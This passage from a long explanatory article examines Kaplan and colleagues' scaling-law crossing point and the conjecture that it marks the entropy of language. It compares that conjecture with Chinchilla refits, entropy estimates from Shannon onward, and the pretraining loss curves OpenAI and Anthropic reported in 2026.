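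The joint law of Kaplan and colleagues also has a positive term for model size, so its loss is always above L(D). At the worked crossing, with 1.2 × 10^12 parameters and 2.5 × 10^11 tokens, the joint law with the constants of the separate fits gives about 1.69 nats, just above the L(D) bound of 1.67. The difference is clearer at 10^6 PF-days, where the joint law gives 1.49 nats for the efficient plan and L(C) gives 1.33. The contradiction was between curves that the team had fitted separately, and the joint law did not contain it.

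This consistency is weak evidence for the new equation, because a sum of positive terms rules out a crossing whatever the data look like. The data term also measures something different from the original L(D). Hoffmann and colleagues derive it for a single pass through the data, and their scaling runs used less than one epoch. L(D) came from repeated passes with early stopping, which can extract more from the same text. The equation therefore can't show how low the loss could go on a fixed dataset, or whether an efficient single-pass curve, extrapolated far enough, would reach a separately measured limit for repeated passes.

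Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, also question the additive form itself. The additive form implies that the benefit of a larger model doesn't depend on the amount of data, but in two large sets of training runs, increasing both together helped more than the sum predicts. Their equation raises the sum of the two terms to a power k before adding E, so k = 1 gives the additive form. On the main datasets, k was between 0.31 and 0.45, and the errors in predicting larger models or longer runs fell by roughly half or more. The original Chinchilla data gave a k much closer to 1. Like the additive form, this equation excludes a crossing by construction, so its better fit doesn't show whether one would occur.

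The estimate of an equal split depends less on the choice of equation. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla data with flexible methods, including a small neural network, that don't assume an additive form. These methods fitted the data better, and the neural network's estimate of the efficient allocation agreed fairly well with exponents of 0.51 for model size and 0.49 for data. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) obtained the same two numbers from these data, though it fixed the loss exponents in advance at values that imply an equal split.

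### Whether the equal split holds at larger scale

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues found that the published parameter counts of the Chinchilla models differ by up to 15 percent from those implied by their architectures. The best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter whichever count they used. But when they subtracted a constant number of parameters from every model, larger runs appeared to need fewer tokens per parameter. Pearce and Song found that leaving out embeddings causes an error in the same direction.

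More recent training runs give exponents on both sides of one half. Meta used the parabola method to plan Llama 3 405B, which was trained with about 440,000 PF-days, and got a data exponent of 0.537. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recovered the data from Meta's smaller planning runs and reproduced that figure. It also showed that the parabola method can be biased, because the real curve of loss against model size is not a parabola and the tested sizes may not be centered on the best one. Fitting the loss equation directly gave nearly equal values of α and β, which implies a data exponent of about 0.51. At the compute of Llama 3 405B, the parabola method gives about 60 percent more tokens than the direct fit.

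With the original L(C) and L(D), this difference would decide whether the lines ever cross, since the threshold of 0.526 lies between 0.51 and 0.537. In practice, the difference matters much less. Czech and colleagues estimate that the biased plan wastes 6.5 percent of the compute.

The results differ more between the two datasets in Videau and colleagues' study. In one, the best number of tokens per parameter falls as compute grows, giving a data exponent of about 0.43 to 0.45. In the other it rises, giving an exponent of about 0.54. Videau and colleagues conclude that whether it rises or falls depends on the data and architecture. Even the lowest of these exponents would put the crossing above 10^10 PF-days in the sensitivity test, so the case against an exponent of 0.27 doesn't require an exactly equal split.

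There is less evidence near the original crossing point. The largest runs in the two grids that Videau and colleagues used for fitting took about 47 and 11 PF-days, and the direct fit for Llama 3 is an extrapolation from smaller runs. Hoffmann and colleagues compared only Chinchilla and Gopher at large scale. They also found that the best model size began to grow more slowly at their highest compute budgets, which suggests that the data exponent could rise further with scale.

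## The view that the crossing marks the entropy of language

Kaplan et al. conjecture that L*, about 1.7 nats per token, marks the entropy of language. They argue that under compute-efficient training, a model can't grow past N* unless its data requirements change qualitatively, perhaps because a model of that size has already extracted all the reliable information in text. If so, the loss should level off at or before L*.

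The first step of the argument is weak, because a plan running short of data at 2.5 × 10^11 tokens doesn't establish that more text would fail to lower the loss. If L(D) continues, the loss keeps falling with more data, reaching 1.17 nats at 10^13 tokens. The conjecture therefore requires both laws to flatten near their crossing, whereas Henighan and colleagues' hypothesis requires only L(C) to bend.

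L* also depends on how a lab divides its compute, which can't change the entropy of a text. In the sensitivity test, increasing only the growth rate of data lowered L* to 0.03 nats.

### The added-noise argument

Kaplan and colleagues also asked how the curves would look if the loss had a floor. They imagined adding random tokens to every context the model sees. On a token drawn at random from their vocabulary of 50,257, any model's average loss is at least ln 50,257, or 10.8 nats. Ten such tokens after each context of 1,024 would raise the loss by about 0.1 nats per original token, and no amount of training could remove that increase.

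The noise raises L(C) and L(D) by the same constant, so they still meet at the same compute, model size and amount of data, and only L* rises. Kaplan and colleagues accept this, and add that the crossing might mean something even if it comes after the loss has leveled off.

This concession weakens the conjecture more than they acknowledge. For two bodies of text with the same learnable structure but very different amounts of noise, the curves would cross at the same horizontal position, so that position carries no information about the entropy. The height L* does rise with the noise, as an estimate of entropy should. But if each curve is a floor plus a falling power law, the curves meet where the two power-law parts are equal and still positive, so L* would be higher than the entropy by an unknown amount. Equating L* with the entropy requires assuming that almost nothing learnable remains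 at the crossing. The image experiments don't support this assumption, because the lines still crossed after the floor had been subtracted.

### Comparing 1.7 nats with other estimates

Tokens differ between models, so a comparison needs a common unit. At 4.3 characters per token, 1.7 nats per token is 0.395 nats per character. Dividing by ln 2 converts this to about 0.57 bits per character. The lowest value of L* in the recalculation, 1.42 nats per token, gives about 0.48 bits per character.

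Claude Shannon made the classic estimate of the entropy of English in 1951. He had a person guess a text one letter at a time and derived bounds on the entropy from the number of guesses. When the person knew the preceding 100 letters, the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. L* is slightly below this range, but this is not a serious problem because the two measurements differ. Shannon used an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. Kaplan and colleagues' models also saw more context, up to 1,024 tokens or about 4,400 characters, and more context can only reduce the remaining uncertainty.

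A language model's average loss on new text gives an upper limit on the entropy of language, because the loss can't be lower than the entropy. In 2018 Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii extrapolated the losses of neural models to infinite data and infinite context, and got 1.12 bits per character for English. In 2023 Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind used Chinchilla to compress a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 8.3 percent of their original size, not counting the size of the model. That is 0.66 bits per byte, and a byte is about one character in English. The DeepSeek-V3 technical report (2024) reports a loss of 0.54 bits per byte on the Pile for Meta's Llama 3 405B.

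The last figure is a little below 0.57, but it doesn't refute the conjecture. The Pile contains a good deal of computer code, which is easier to predict than prose, and a model trained on some of the test text can score below the entropy. The figures do show that an extrapolated limit can be far too high, since 1.12 bits looked reasonable in 2018.

A more striking comparison is with the irreducible loss of 1.69 nats per token that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted two years later. It is almost exactly L* and came from different experiments, but the match is still weak evidence. Hoffmann and colleagues used different text and a different tokenizer, with about 32,000 possible tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues warn that the constants in their own laws depend on the tokenization and have no fundamental meaning. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues then moved the irreducible loss to 1.82. That correction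 matters because L(C) falls from 1.82 to 1.69 with only about four times the compute. The two numbers also play different roles. Under the refit, the best model at 10^4 PF-days is still 0.14 nats above the irreducible loss, whereas under the conjecture a model of finite size reaches the floor.

### Why a floor is hard to locate

*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* treats the irreducible loss as an estimate of the data's entropy, and the rest of the loss as the distance between the model's predictions and the true distribution. This interpretation holds only if an infinitely large Transformer with unlimited data could model the distribution exactly. Henighan and colleagues could fit an irreducible loss for images, video and generated math problems. For language, they fitted a power law with no irreducible term to the GPT-3 family's results, because "we cannot yet obtain a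 meaningful estimate" of the entropy of language even from the largest models.

Their other fits show why such constants should be read with caution. For the math problems, the model-size trend gives a floor of 0.28 nats per token and the compute trend gives 0.14, a discrepancy they think weight decay may have caused. A per-token floor also depends on how the data is divided up, as well as on what it contains. For the same collection of photographs, the floor is about 3.1 nats per token at 8×8 pixels, 2.6 at 16×16 and 2.2 at 32×32.

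Very different floors can produce nearly the same loss curve over a limited range. Suppose the loss is 2.0 nats and currently falls with a slope of 0.1 on logarithmic axes. This fits a floor of zero with an exponent of 0.1, a floor of 1.0 with an exponent of 0.2, or a floor of 1.5 with an exponent of 0.4. With ten times more data, the three laws predict losses of 1.59, 1.63 and 1.70 nats. Better regularization alone lowered the loss by more than the differences between these predictions in Kim and colleagues' experiments, so a change of training recipe along the way could easily hide which law is right.

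It isn't certain that language has a floor above zero at all. In 1990 the engineer Wolfgang Hilberg replotted Shannon's estimates and saw that the uncertainty about the next letter fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of letters before it. If that continued forever, the uncertainty would approach zero. Łukasz Dębowski, in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (December 2025), connects a more general form of this idea to neural scaling laws. In that form, the total entropy of a text of n tokens is

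H(n) = hn + An^β, with β between 0 and 1

Here h is the long-run entropy per token, which may be zero, and A is a constant. The second term measures what a reader can learn from the text and use again later. An ideal learner's loss on the next token is the rate at which H(n) grows. This rate is h plus a term proportional to n^(β−1), so the loss follows a scaling law with a floor of h.

Dębowski illustrates this with an artificial text called the Santa Fe process. It uses an endless list of yes-or-no questions whose answers are fixed in advance. Each token names a randomly chosen question and gives its answer, and questions further down the list come up less often, following a power law. The choice of question can never be predicted, so it accounts for h. The answers can be learned because they never change, but however long the text grows, some questions have not come up yet.

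The loss on such a text has a floor, h, but there is no N* or D* at which a model has extracted all the reliable information. The loss just approaches h ever more slowly. If natural language resembles this process, the conjecture is wrong about the kind of limit that entropy imposes, whatever the value of h. It is an open question whether natural language does, because the hypothesis concerns infinitely long texts and the data are finite.

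### Training runs past the crossing

The conjecture predicts that the loss will stop falling at about 1.7 nats on Kaplan and colleagues' text. Training runs passed the crossing's level of compute years ago. The figure for xAI's Grok 4 is an estimate by Epoch AI, and the model's parameter and token counts are not public. The row for the crossing uses the appendix formula for data.

| Run | Compute (PF-days) | Parameters | Tokens |
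|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3,640 | 175 billion | 300 billion |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 6,700 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| *The crossing* | 11,000 | 1.2 trillion | 250 billion |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 440,000 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5.8 million | – | – |

GPT-3 came close to the crossing. It used about a third of the compute at that point and slightly more text than the plan calls for there. The trend for its model family gives it a loss of 1.73 nats, a few hundredths above L*, and shows no clear bend.

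Llama 3 405B used about 40 times the compute at the crossing, C*, or about 20 times after adjusting for batch size. But Meta did not follow Kaplan et al.'s 2020 plan, which at this compute calls for about 17 trillion parameters and 670 billion tokens. Under that plan, L(C) predicts a loss of 1.39 nats, below the L(D) lower bound of 1.52. With Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens, the bound falls to 1.13 nats, and the contradiction disappears. Training past 10^4 PF-days therefore did not test the two laws.

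Measuring Llama's bits per character on unseen pages like those in WebText2 could still test the entropy conjecture. For a model of Llama's size and training data, the joint law of Kaplan and colleagues predicts a loss of 1.51 nats per token on their text, or 0.51 bits per character, which is below the conjecture's minimum of 0.57. The Pile result above can't be used for this test because the Pile is a different mixture of text.

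Later runs are harder to place because developers publish less about them. Sam McCandlish, who led the 2020 study with Kaplan and is now chief architect at the AI company Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less than 10^26 operations each, or 1.2 million PF-days (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure includes training after pretraining. A commenter there pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

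### The loss curves of 2026

For several years, leading developers also kept their losses secret. Then, on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's results in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a proposal for shared limits on loss. The paper gives log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss in nats per token. GPT-3.5 had about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a later model that produced major results in mathematics had about 0.76.

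Two days later, the evaluation group METR analyzed the series in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the released models' losses by date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

From 2022 to early 2026, the loss fell by only 0.022 a year, a total decline about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which is almost three years older. The later fall shows that the loss was not near its floor, though someone with access to these numbers in 2025 might well have concluded that it was. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years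 and then applied two years of accumulated research at once.

Part of the curve's shape may come from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern. thezvi considers it possible but doubtful, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small. OpenAI also changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. If the new tokens covered 5 percent more text on average, a model that predicted the text as well as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. This could make the slow stretch look flatter than it was, but it couldn't produce the fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

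Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 with the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes the loss as a measure of how well a model compresses text before reinforcement learning, the later stage that trains it on tasks. The curve runs from Claude 1, released in 2023, to three internal models from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 reports a large drop in loss for the November model. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the two companies' curves can be compared in shape but not in height, because each company uses its own data and units.

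Together the curves are good evidence against a general plateau in pretraining. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4 had already used about 240,000 PF-days, far past the crossing, and OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 16 percent since. But OpenAI measured that loss on code from its own codebase, and code is expected to give a lower loss, so the 0.76 nats can't be compared with the 1.7 nats for web pages.

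The curves don't test the 2020 power law either, because they plot loss against date. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. If the slope of L(C) held for this code, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 37 times the compute. OpenAI may have used much less and made up the difference with better methods. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* describes the same ambiguity in the losses of 231 earlier models, where the effects of scale and efficiency are hard to separate by date.

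### What the last fraction of a nat is worth

According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, Pachocki also acknowledges that nobody knows the entropy of the text being measured, and that close to this limit a tiny fall in loss could bring a large gain in ability. Kaplan and colleagues had made a similar point with their noise experiment. If the entropy were 1.5 nats, a fall in loss from 1.60 to 1.55 would be only about 3 percent, but it would remove half of what the model still had to learn.

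Experiments on images offer some support for this. Henighan and colleagues took models trained to generate 32×32-pixel images and trained them further to classify the objects in photographs. The classification loss kept falling as a power law in model size, even where the generative loss was flattening out near its irreducible level. They conclude that a model close to the irreducible loss may still have important things to learn about the content of images, which may lie in the last few bits.

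The experiment used small images and a single kind of task, so applying its result to text is a guess. If the result does hold for text, even a loss curve that had flattened at 1.7 nats would not have shown that language models had reached their best performance.
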